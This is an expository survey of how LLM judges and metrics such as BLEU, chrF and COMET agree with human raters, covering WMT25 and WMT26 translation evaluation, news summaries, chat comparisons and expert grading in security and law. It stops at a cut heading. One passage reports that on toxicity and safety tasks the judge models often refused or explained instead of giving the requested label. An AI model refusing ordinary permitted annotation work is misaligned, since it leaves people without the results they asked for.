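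Scores from LLM judges are harder to reproduce than scores from learned metrics, because most evaluators use a model hosted by a company that can change it. Popov and colleagues list unannounced updates and the withdrawal of old versions among the limitations of their method. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness between runs, but scores can still change after an update. A temperature of 0 also isn't always advisable. Guttmann and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 1 because Google's documentation recommends against lowering it.

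Open-weight judges avoid silent updates because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Guttmann and colleagues chose models with at most 30 billion parameters for this reason, and because a translation company can run them on its own machines without sending confidential documents elsewhere. *CoCA* also uses an open-weight judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at a temperature of 0. Its scores follow HealthBench's formula but are not directly comparable with scores from a GPT-4 judge, because a stricter judge lowers every system's result.

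For the same reason, a team that moves to a newer judge can't compare its new scores with its old ones until it rescores the old outputs with the new judge. It can do that only if it saved those outputs.

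## Agreement with human raters in machine translation

An LLM judge that marks 10,000 translations for $20 is good value only if its marks agree with human ratings. Machine translation has the longest record of checking this, mostly from WMT, the annual conference whose ratings also trained COMET and MetricX-25. In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics competition told researchers to stop using BLEU. In 2025, however, BLEU agreed with human raters better than COMET-22, a widely used version of COMET. In 2026 LLM judges did much better on single passages than both simple metrics like BLEU and trained metrics like COMET, but chrF, which is as simple as BLEU, still ranked translation systems better than COMET-22 did.

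### How WMT tests a metric

WMT runs two linked competitions. In one, teams translate a new test set, the organisers add translations from LLMs and online translation services, and professional annotators rate a selection of the translations. In the other, developers of metrics and judges, which WMT calls auto-raters, score the same translations without seeing the human ratings. The organisers then measure how closely the scores agree with those ratings.

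In 2025, annotators marked errors and gave scores from 0 to 100 (the ESA protocol) for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and used MQM for the other two. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the guidelines called an ESA score of 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". To save effort, annotators rated only the half of the source passages whose translations differed most. This makes it easier to tell systems apart, but the agreement figures leave out the passages that most systems translate similarly.

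For system-level agreement, WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Ordinary pairwise accuracy ignores how clearly the humans preferred the winner, whereas SPA takes their certainty into account. For each pair of systems, the organisers compute a p-value from the human scores, which is close to 0 if the first system is clearly better, close to 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if the scores can't separate them. They compute another from the metric's scores. Then

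SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Suppose the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.45. Both favour the first system, so ordinary accuracy is 1, but SPA is only 0.57 because the human scores separate the systems much more clearly than the metric's scores do. If the p-values are 0.48 and 0.52, they favour different systems, so ordinary accuracy is 0, but SPA is 0.96 because the p-values are nearly equal.

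A useless metric gets an SPA of about 0.5. The organisers confirmed this with Sentinel-src, a model that scores a translation from the source text alone. It gives every translation of the same text the same score, and its SPA in 2025 was 0.509.

For segment-level agreement, the organisers compare every two translations of the same passage:

accuracy = (pairs that both put in the same order + pairs that both call a tie) / (all pairs)

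Metrics that score to many decimal places almost never produce exact ties, so the organisers treat small differences as ties and choose the cut-off that gives each metric its best result.

### The case against BLEU

WMT used to judge metrics at the system level mainly by their Pearson correlation with human scores, and BLEU often did well. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) argued that a few terrible systems could account for much of this success. Suppose people give four systems 80, 81, 82 and 83 points, and a metric gives them 32, 30, 33 and 31. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system that gets 40 from people and 10 from the metric raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric still can't rank the four good systems.

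Mathur and colleagues removed such outliers from WMT data and found that many correlations fell sharply. They also counted how often a metric's score improved without a significant difference in human ratings, and how often a metric failed to detect a difference that human raters saw. They recommended replacing BLEU with chrF, YiSi-1 or the learned metric ESIM. YiSi-1 compares words by their embeddings, much as BERTScore does, and gives rare words more weight.

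The report on the WMT22 metrics competition, by Freitag and colleagues, has "Stop Using BLEU" in its subtitle. It compared metrics with MQM ratings by professional translators for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, covering news, social media, online shopping and customer chat. COMET-22 ranked the two systems in the same order as the raters in 83.9% of system pairs, compared with 73.4% for chrF and 70.8% for BLEU.

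That was strong evidence for the conditions tested. All three pairs involve languages with plenty of training data, and the annotators rated single sentences, the same kind of text COMET was trained on.

### The reversal at WMT25

The 2025 test set changed both conditions. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers picked difficult news, speech and social media texts with a model that estimates how hard a text is to translate. Passages averaged roughly 100 words. The new target languages included Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic.

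Lavie and colleagues compared 48 auto-raters on the output of around 20 translation systems per language pair. Twelve were general-purpose LLMs that the organisers prompted for a score, without a reference or worked examples. The table gives averages for some of the auto-raters over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Auto-rater | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
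| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge (OpenAI's o3) with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap metric | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap metric | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
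| Mistral 7B | LLM judge, no reference | 0.527 | 0.274 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly better than BLEU at identifying which of two systems translates better. But only five of the twelve general-purpose LLMs beat BLEU at the system level, and the five smallest, with seven or eight billion parameters, scored between 0.527 and 0.667. Mistral 7B was hardly more informative than a model that ignores the translation.

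None of the twelve metrics beat BLEU on single passages. TASER-Ref, which is not one of the twelve, narrowly did, using the reference translation. The same team's version without a reference scored 0.499. The differences among the leading metrics at this level are small, however, and COMET-22 trails BLEU by only 0.004. BLEU's strong result is less surprising than its replacements' failure to clearly outperform it.

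Lavie and colleagues offer several possible causes, without claiming to know which mattered most: the texts were hard, the passages were long, there were fewer passages per language pair than in earlier years, and both the languages and the quality of the translations varied more. Long passages probably help overlap metrics, because one synonym that doesn't match the reference counts for less in 100 words than in ten. They may hurt COMET-22, which was trained on older WMT ratings. The wide range of quality may also have recreated conditions similar to those of 2002, for which BLEU was designed.

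The choice of measure didn't produce the reversal at the system level. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was fairly new, and calculating it meant averaging BLEU over single passages, which isn't how BLEU is supposed to work. The organisers therefore repeated the system-level comparison with ordinary "hard" pairwise accuracy, which needs no such averaging. BLEU went from 0.770 to 0.767, COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.701, and GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849. The main difference was that SPA separated the auto-raters into 20 statistically distinct groups and hard accuracy into only 10.

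COMET-22 did poorly partly because some of the competing translation systems had been trained on metrics like it. Without those systems, its SPA rose to 0.770, level with BLEU's 0.769.

That doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 did so well on systems and so badly on passages. Ties, which G-Eval's weighted scores were meant to prevent, may be part of the answer. If an LLM gives two translations 85 each, no cut-off can separate them. Averaging over a whole test set removes this problem. GEMBA-v2, a version of GEMBA that gets finer scores by averaging ten runs, reached 0.533 on passages with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Its prompt is also different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

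### When the reference is worse than the translation

In 2025, human reference translations were often a poor standard for overlap metrics. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators rate the references in the same way as the machine output, and the references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. For English–Chinese, the reference ranked between 11th and 13th out of 19. A system that translated better than the reference had to differ from it, and those differences would have lowered its BLEU score.

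Lavie and colleagues measured how weak reference translations affect metrics' agreement with human raters. They compared five language pairs in which the reference ranked first with three in which it ranked in the middle (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). System-level agreement was lower in the pairs with weak references, by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU, 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1.

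The two groups contain different languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality. GPT-4.1 was given no references in either group, so its small drop must have another cause. Several small LLM judges, also given no references, did much better in the group with weak references; Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.199. They probably handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian and Icelandic, two of the languages in the other group. Even so, all five reference-matching baselines lost between 0.143 and 0.163, more than three times as much as any other auto-rater, and weak references are the obvious reason.

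An evaluator with a mediocre reference translation should therefore trust BLEU less than its average of 0.770 suggests. This problem will become more common as systems improve, since fewer human translations will be clearly better than the machine output.

### Missing a broken translation

A metric can rank systems well on average and still miss an unusable translation. Some systems at WMT25 wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task asked for Cyrillic, or standard Arabic when it asked for Egyptian Arabic. These outputs reached the human annotators because the organisers' automatic filter had found no major problems in them.

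Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first annotator gave it fewer than 10 points out of 100. For each auto-rater, they looked for the cut-off that best identified these translations and reported F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic. They compared the auto-raters with a second human annotator.

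For English–Serbian, the second annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42%, BLEU 18% and chrF 17%. The BLEU and chrF figures are odd because text in the Latin alphabet shares almost no letters with a Cyrillic reference and should score close to zero. Neither metric was useful for detecting the problem. Some LLM judges also did poorly. GEMBA-v2, which ranked third at the system level across the 14 language pairs with references, reached only 29% here.

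The Arabic scores are much higher, but they are much less informative. The second annotator scored 98%, and almost every auto-rater scored between 76% and 84%. Sentinel-src, which doesn't see the translation, also scored 76%. A rater that called every translation catastrophic would get the same score if about 61% of them were. Most auto-raters had little or no ability to tell which Arabic translations were catastrophic.

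For English–Russian, however, the second annotator scored only 13%, slightly below GPT-4.1's 15%. Few translations were that bad, and the two annotators evidently didn't agree on which ones. We can learn very little about a metric from a low score on such data.

### How large a BLEU gain has to be

Developers usually compare systems of similar quality and want to know whether a new version that scores one or two points higher is really better. Lavie and colleagues tested whether the human scores differed significantly for every pair of systems from the 14 language pairs. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human scores for each difference in metric score.

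Two systems' BLEU scores must differ by 3.0 points, on the usual scale of 0 to 100, for there to be an 80% chance that human raters also see a significant difference in the same direction. The equivalent figures are 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1's scores out of 100. A smaller figure doesn't mean that a metric is more sensitive, because the scales differ.

A second curve shows that a BLEU difference of only 0.87 has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. A team whose new system gains 1.5 points can therefore pass a significance test and still have no good evidence that readers would notice the improvement. The test shows only that the gain is unlikely to be an accident of which sentences were in the test set, not that BLEU measures quality. Many researchers have used an even lower threshold of 0.5 points, which doesn't reliably indicate either statistical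 significance or a difference readers would notice.

The 3.0-point figure pools very different languages, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using it in place of human evaluation. The figure is still a useful check on older papers that report gains of half a point.

### What happened in 2026

WMT26 changed the test again. According to the task description (WMT26, 2026), annotators scored three translations of a passage side by side. Where there were references, they were machine translations that people had corrected or the organisers had selected automatically, and no longer translations that people had written from scratch.

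*Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces official WMT26 scores for ten auto-raters on the eight language pairs that the organisers prioritised. The table shows most of them.

| Auto-rater | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Overlap metric | 0.890 | 0.601 |
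| spBLEU | BLEU on word fragments | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly | LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | Learned metric, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The 2025 reversal held for ranking systems but not for judging single passages. chrF and spBLEU still ranked systems more accurately than COMET-22, and clearly more accurately than COMETKiwi. On single passages, where no general-purpose LLM had beaten BLEU the year before, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were far ahead of every older metric in the table. Tencent's selection leaves out plain BLEU and YiSi-1, the 2025 winner on single passages, but both would have to score far higher than the closely related metrics in the table to catch up.

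Better models are one likely reason. Another is that the segment-level measure changed. It is now a Pearson correlation between the gaps in human scores and the gaps in the auto-rater's scores, for translations that annotators saw on the same screen. A judge gets credit for scoring two translations far apart when their quality differs greatly, and it is no longer penalized as heavily for ties. The 0.736 of 2026 and the 0.489 of 2025 therefore aren't on the same scale, and measuring how much the models themselves have improved would require rescoring the 2025 data with the newer judges.

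The new references could also have changed the results for chrF and spBLEU. A corrected machine translation probably shares more wording with other machine translations than a human translation written from scratch does, which would reduce the penalty for legitimate paraphrase. Using one as a reference might also favour the system that produced the original draft.

The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the official findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That would be a marked change from 2025, when the small open models did badly. The subtitle fits Guttmann and colleagues' claim that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are a workable alternative to commercial ones. Tencent's table includes no compact open models. Its one older open-weight judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, ranked below chrF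 at both levels, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model evaluates translations.

Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, tops the original table. It uses Gemini 3.6 Flash with a rubric and scores 0.744 at the segment level, compared with 0.736 for the same model with the organisers' prompt. At the system level it scores slightly lower, 0.920 against 0.924. The quality of its judgements evidently comes mostly from the model.

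### How consistent the human raters are

All of these figures use human scores as the standard, so their value depends on how closely professionals agree. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side protocol that WMT26 later used. Professional translators scored ten English–Japanese translations of each passage, including one by a human. Two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, depending on how many translations they saw at once. When the same annotator scored the same translation twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points.

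Annotators disagreed least, by 17 points, when three translations were on the screen. The ten systems' average scores in that condition ranged from 64.5 to 83.2, so the gap between the best and worst systems was about as large as the typical gap between two people reading the same translation. Averaging over the 97 passages reduces the noise to about two points, if the annotators' errors are independent. That is enough to separate good systems from weak ones, but the top three, at 83.2, 82.6 and 81.3, are too close to rank reliably, so a metric that orders them differently isn't necessarily wrong.

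Showing three translations together instead of one also cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Faster ratings matter because the obvious remedy for noisy raters is to hire more of them.

Annotators also miss many errors. Popov and colleagues had expert linguists mark the errors in English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25 and compared the result with the standard WMT annotations. The WMT annotators found 12.3% of the errors that an expert marked, while a fellow expert found 46.8%. The experts had more detailed instructions, which invite longer lists of errors, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained on serious errors alone (26.6% versus 65.3%). When the WMT annotators did mark an error, they were usually right, as 61.9% of their errors matched an expert's, compared with 44.3% for a fellow expert.

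If the official ratings omit most of the errors in a passage, an auto-rater that finds them will appear to disagree with people. The 2025 segment-level results may therefore underrate the best auto-raters and overrate metrics that are insensitive to the same subtle errors the annotators missed.

### Languages with fewer resources

The widest recent comparison of people and LLMs as annotators comes from Apple. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, collected two independent rounds of MQM annotation for long web texts in 70 language pairs, and added public data from WMT23 and WMT25. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

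α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it works with numerical scores and treats a disagreement of 40 points as worse than one of 5. Almaghout and colleagues tested an LLM by replacing one of the human annotators with it and checking whether alpha went down.

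In the WMT23 English–German data, people agreed with each other significantly better than any of the four LLMs agreed with people. In the Chinese–English data, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But all the alpha values, including those between people, were well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

Agreement between humans fell sharply for low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. This makes a claim that an LLM "matches human agreement" hard to interpret in the languages where people would most like to replace scarce annotators. If two professionals barely agree on a translation, an LLM judge can match their level of agreement by being equally inconsistent. Almaghout and colleagues report an example from the better-resourced WMT23 language pairs. For identifying error-free passages,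 the F1 between human annotators was 0.10, and the F1 between Qwen3.5 and the humans was 0.15. Qwen3.5's advantage was statistically significant, but both scores are low.

The LLMs also had trouble detecting when a translation was in the wrong language or regional variant, as happened with Latin-script Serbian at WMT25. Learned metrics tend to reproduce the distribution of their training data, so they give low scores to translations into low-resource languages regardless of the individual text. BLEU could not be used for the two WMT25 language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai. On those pairs, COMETKiwi's system-level agreement averaged 0.517, barely above the 0.501 of Sentinel-src, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.725.

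For a team working on Maasai, a strong LLM judge is the best automatic way to tell which of two systems is better, but there is little basis for using it to decide whether an individual translation is safe to publish.

### What agreement with raters leaves open

A judge can also look reliable just because its scores are consistent. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations and ran TransRubric ten times on each. The scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across annotators and 3.3 across runs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures disagreement among ten people and the second measures how much a single judge varies when repeated. A judge could overrate literal translations in every run and still have a low standard deviation.

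Accuracy is the more useful comparison. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the ten annotators, three of whom beat it. The standard was an average of the annotators' own scores after experts had revised them, which should have favoured the humans. But 59.9% is modest for someone who has to choose between two particular translations.

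Agreement with raters also does not show what a metric responds to. Besides Sentinel-src, the WMT25 organisers ran Sentinel-cand, which sees the translation but neither the source nor the reference, so it cannot check whether the meeting moved to Friday or Monday. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.494, slightly higher than GPT-4.1's 0.489. Clumsy translations are often inaccurate, so a model can agree with raters fairly often by judging style alone. That connection will weaken as systems get better at writing fluent sentences that are wrong. To test whether a metric checks meaning, researchers have to change the meaning and leave the rest of the text alone, as WMT's challenge sets try to do.

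Human ratings are also a proxy for how well a translation serves its readers. Annotators score a translation without using it to assemble furniture or take medicine, for example. They may deduct only a few points from a long passage for a wrong digit in a dose, and a metric that reproduces their scores will still show perfect agreement with them.

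## Agreement with human raters on summaries, chat and expert writing

A translation has to preserve the meaning of its source. Summaries can differ in which facts they keep, and chat answers can vary much more, so people have more room to disagree about their quality. In 2022, readers preferred news summaries that ROUGE ranked last. Since then, LLM judges have agreed closely with people on some chat and expert tasks and hardly at all on others. Part of this variation comes from differences among the human raters. On one set of summaries, the same judge looks fairly accurate or useless depending on which group of people supplied the ratings.

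### ROUGE and the GPT-3 summaries

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared three summarisers on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. BRIO was one of the best systems trained on existing collections of news summaries. T0 follows instructions, but its training data also included some of those collections. The third, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, received only the article and a request for a three-sentence summary (CNN) or a one-sentence summary (BBC). For each article, three crowdworkers picked the best and worst of the three summaries, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web.

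The new articles had no reference summaries, so Goyal and colleagues computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each standard test set. The table lists the votes on the new articles beside the ROUGE-L scores (0 to 100) for older articles from the same news source.

| System | Voted best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Voted best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
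| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

The votes add up to slightly more than 100% because raters could choose more than one summary. Researchers had previously regarded a difference of five ROUGE points as large enough to trust. GPT-3 trailed BRIO by 7 points on CNN and 20 on the BBC, and BERTScore also ranked it last of the three. The votes and the scores come from different articles, so they can't be correlated, but the choice of articles seems unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

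A more likely cause is that BRIO and T0 had learned to imitate the kind of reference summary used to compute ROUGE. Newsroom, one of the four test sets, was not in T0's training data, and it was the only one on which GPT-3 scored higher than T0 (22.2 to 21.4).

### How much of the failure came from the references

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested ten LLMs on two of the same collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum (BBC articles). Three crowdworkers rated each summary for faithfulness to the article (yes or no) and for coherence and relevance (1 to 5).

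Instruction tuning mattered more than size. On CNN/DailyMail, an instruction-tuned model with 350 million parameters averaged 4.02 for coherence, while GPT-3 without instruction tuning, which is 500 times as large, averaged 2.65. It often failed to follow the instruction, in one case adding an irrelevant question after its summary. When Zhang and colleagues put five example summaries in the prompt, its coherence rose to 3.95, so it could evidently summarise reasonably well and had scored low because it didn't follow the instruction.

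The references were poor and came from text already published on news sites. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompanied the articles, and XSum uses each article's opening sentence, which its creators removed from the text given to systems. An XSum reference can therefore contain facts that the remaining text lacks. Raters gave the XSum references an average faithfulness of 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for summaries from the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3.

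ROUGE-L agreed well with human raters when the reference summaries were good. For relevance on CNN/DailyMail, its ranking of systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.72 with the human ranking, meaning it ordered about 86% of pairs correctly. For faithfulness on XSum, τ was −0.27, or about 37% of pairs ordered correctly. BERTScore can recognise synonyms, but its figures were almost identical (0.70 and −0.23), so this didn't help when the reference itself was wrong.

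To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 a summary for new references. Using these references changed ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum from negative to clearly positive. Weak references therefore explain much of ROUGE's failure, as they did for BLEU at WMT25, but not all of it. On CNN/DailyMail, where τ was high, ROUGE-L still gave higher scores to systems trained on that dataset than to LLMs that people rated at least as highly. When Zhang and colleagues compared LLMs only with each other, a lead of more than five ROUGE-L points usually corresponded to better human ratings.

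Better references have become much easier to produce since then. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses references written by LLMs, which can produce hundreds in a few hours. These replace the scraped bullet points, but ROUGE then measures how closely a summary resembles the writing of the LLM that produced the references. Asking people may also take less work than evaluators expect. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) found that a preference for one news summariser over another emerges after about 50 examples.

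### Chat answers

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), an early trial of LLM judges on summaries, found that ChatGPT sometimes matched human ratings better than existing metrics did, but that its performance depended heavily on the prompt. The study that popularized LLM judges came two months later and focused on chat.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues ruled out BLEU and ROUGE for such open-ended questions, but researchers who train models on BLEU have since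 measured its agreement with chat preferences.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters picked the same winner 81% of the time. These usually cited figures leave out ties and comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which together make up about a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. On the follow-up questions, people agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 agreed with them (66%).

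A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. Suppose that on every question nine people in ten prefer the same answer. Two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with a random person 90% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because both people's individual errors affect a comparison between two people, while only one person's errors affect a comparison with a consistent judge.

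The 85% also depends on which models were in the test. For pairs of models with similar win rates, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement rose to nearly 100% as the gap in win rates grew. The test included models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many pairs were easy to tell apart. A developer choosing between two versions of one chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

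Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The two weaker judges often changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. These inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, so excluding ties hid the judges' main weakness.

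When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them may have been correcting real mistakes. But GPT-4's explanations are evidently persuasive, which is a good reason to collect human votes before raters see the judge model's.

### Twenty tasks in one test

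*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) collects 20 datasets with existing human judgements, together called JUDGE-BENCH, and has 11 LLMs repeat the annotation, usually with the instructions given to the human raters. The datasets cover translation, summaries, dialogue, reasoning, toxicity and more.

GPT-4o, one of the two best models, had an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded scores. Its agreement with human raters varied widely between datasets. Its kappa was 0.84 on a test of whether answers follow instructions and 0.72 on the QAGS dataset of summaries, where Bavaresco and colleagues estimated 0.74 for a single human rater against the group. On dialogue replies from the Topical Chat dataset, its kappa was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for people.

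Agreement was lowest for toxicity and safety. Models often refused to answer, or wrote an explanation when the prompt asked for a label. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid answer with a random one, which pushes kappa towards zero. But random answers can't explain GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 on one set of safety ratings, which means it disagreed with people more than chance would predict. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably improve agreement on any kind of task.

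Bavaresco and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded tasks, and more on human-written text than on model-written text. The second pattern is a problem for using models to evaluate LLMs, since the text being judged is model-written. However, both patterns come from comparing different datasets. Experts and non-experts rated different texts on different qualities, so the gap between them could come from the tasks.

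### Two groups of raters, one set of summaries

SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news summaries, allows a cleaner comparison because three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary on the same four qualities. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) scored all the summaries with Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. Scores from the 32-billion-parameter version had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings across the four qualities, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings. The model therefore agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers, which is the opposite of the pattern in JUDGE-BENCH.

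The crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings as poorly as Qwen2.5 did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. From the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to one 64 times as large, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

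Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in each group's ratings depended on which of the 16 systems had written the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' agreement with each other therefore wasn't about which system summarises better. Their ratings depended more on the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation.

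Nobody knows why. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, which would have brought their ratings closer together. Crowdworkers don't always have this problem, since those in Zhang and colleagues' study separated good systems from bad ones by wide margins. Before using human ratings to validate a judge, an evaluator can test whether they distinguish the systems at all. Comparing two groups of raters on the same texts is a fuller check, but few datasets allow it.

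### Security reports and legal analysis

Companies increasingly want automated judges for work that only specialists can grade. In medicine, Arora and colleagues found that HealthBench's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Three studies from 2026 ran similar checks in security and law, with very different results.

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate computers that the researchers had broken into, then report what had happened and how to fix it. Security experts divided the ten break-ins into 280 checkpoints, each specifying the evidence a good report should contain. Three LLM judges award up to 3 points per checkpoint for finding the problem and up to 2 for the plan to fix it. For 60 checkpoints, a security expert graded ten agent runs without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores correlated with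 the judges' at 0.96 and differed from them by an average of 0.15 points.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on solutions to 15 German law exam problems. Each problem had three solutions, one by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by an LLM. Three reviewers graded every solution without knowing who had written it. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same ten-criterion, 100-point rubric as the reviewers and also saw an expert's model solution. Its total scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average.

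In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges checked whether each analysis contained the four steps the court follows. They then rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive each step was compared with the court's own reasoning.

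| Study | Human raters | Agreement between judges and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, security | One expert | Pearson 0.96 | Not measured |
| Nagl and colleagues, German law | Three reviewers per solution | Pearson 0.76 | Highest and lowest scores 23.9 points apart on average |
| Raina and colleagues, human rights | Three law students | Spearman 0.16 to 0.33 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.09 |

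The figures are different statistics, and the security study had only one human grader, so it can't show whether a second expert would have given the same scores. But the gap between 0.96 and 0.33 is too wide for the choice of statistic to explain.

The most plausible reason is that some criteria leave more to the grader's judgment than others. A security checkpoint leaves little to judge because the report either identifies the malicious file or doesn't, while a rating of how "comprehensive" a legal argument is, on a scale of 1 to 5, depends on the reader. The German results, which used the same judge and reviewers throughout, fit this explanation. Agreement was highest on criteria with a clear structure, such as whether the solution reached the right result, and lowest on terminology and formal correctness.

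In Raina and colleagues' study, the judges matched the students on 96% to 98% of answers to a yes/no question about whether a step was present. Nearly every answer was yes, so this high raw agreement is not evidence that specific criteria improve agreement.

The German study also found lower agreement on model-written text, as JUDGE-BENCH had. The correlation for correctness of the result fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on LLM-written ones, and the correlations for several other criteria fell by as much or more. GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test of whether it could replace one of the reviewers on the human-written solutions, but failed it on the LLM-written ones. One possible reason is that LLMs write fluently enough to hide a missing step in the argument. However, there were only 15 LLM-written solutions, so the true correlation for correctness could plausibly be anywhere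 from about 0.15 to 0.85. The judges also agreed almost perfectly with the expert on the security reports, which were all written by models, so precise criteria may matter more than who wrote the text.

METEOR, an overlap metric from 2005 that gives credit for synonyms and word stems as well as exact matches, did surprisingly well on the German exams. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.72 with the reviewers' grades, close to the LLM judge's 0.76. German law students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude, in that order, so good answers share a lot of wording with the expert's solution, much as translations in 2002 shared wording with the reference. Nagl and colleagues also checked whether the LLM judge rewarded text for resembling the reference, and found that it scored solutions with a lot of overlap lower than the reviewers did.

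### When the human raters disagree

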